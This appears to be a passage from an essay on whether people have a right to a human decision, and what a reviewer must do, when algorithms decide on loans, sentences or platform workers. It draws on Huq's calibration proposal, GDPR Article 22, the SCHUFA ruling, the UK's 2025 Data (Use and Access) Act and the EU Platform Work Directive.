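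Preferring human decisions can reduce accuracy. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. It went back to relying on human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes. The arguments of Waldron and Susienka would not have applied here, however, because a pipe cannot give an account of itself and has no dignity to respect.

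Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. He expects it to deal with most concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 30 of every 100 people it gives a 30 per cent risk of default do default. Ben's lender already meets this standard, because it gives Ana, Ben and Carl the same 30 per cent risk, and 30 per cent of people like them default.

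A stricter version would also require the model to be calibrated within groups. The lender's model would then fail for hospital patients, because it puts their risk at 30 per cent when their real risk is much lower. But the lender can discover this only if it knows who was in hospital, so statistical calibration alone would do little for Ben. Huq must intend something broader, since fair procedure and privacy are not statistical properties. A court could interpret Huq's right to include a duty to accept new evidence and recalculate. The right would then require something like the message and upload link that got Ben his loan without an employee's involvement.

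This would largely answer people who complain that the record is incomplete, but it would not satisfy anyone who agrees with Susienka or with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because their objection remains even when the machine has all the evidence. The two sides perhaps disagree most about criminal sentences and least about small loans, where a quick correction usually matters more to the borrower than knowing that a person thought hard about the refusal.

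### What the law asks of the reviewer

European law covers parts of all four tasks. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let Ben obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision.

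That lets him put his case to a person. The article does not specify what that person must do, but under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, reviewers should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who only rereads the payment history would probably not meet this standard, at least once Ben had mentioned the hospital.

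In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a clerk who simply follows a score. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would have a duty to explain a score when it might not know how the score was produced, while the agency that could explain it would have no such duty. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee formally approve the outcome. But it also shifts attention to the agency, where a reviewer may know even less about Ben's circumstances than the lender's clerk does.

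An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the same court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the competing interests. The ruling does not oblige the company to justify the rule the system applied.

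In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Ben could then no longer argue that the lender didn't need to automate because a clerk was available. The change mainly concerns when lenders may automate, and would do little to define what a reviewer has to do.

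The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this should happen in February.

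Britain has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, lets organisations automate most of their significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a clerk's signature alone should not exempt a decision from these rules. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. The discharge letter that proves Ben's excuse is health data, so a program that used it to approve him would usually need his explicit consent, though he would presumably give it.

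In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq reads this as requiring a human judge to stay involved, but it does not require the judge to learn anything about the offender that the score leaves out.

The most detailed rules are in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can discuss the decision with a contact person at the platform, receive written reasons and request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. The staff who oversee the algorithms must have the training and authority to override them, and the directive protects these staff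 from dismissal for doing so.

Suppose someone closes a courier's account because the platform's records show that she turned down 40 deliveries in a week, and the courier says that her child was in hospital. Under the directive, she can tell the contact person, and somebody has to consider her case and reply in writing. This does more than the GDPR to give her a hearing and make a person answer for the decision. But the directive does not expressly require anyone to ask her for an explanation before closing her account, so the person who closed it may have seen only the number of deliveries she refused.
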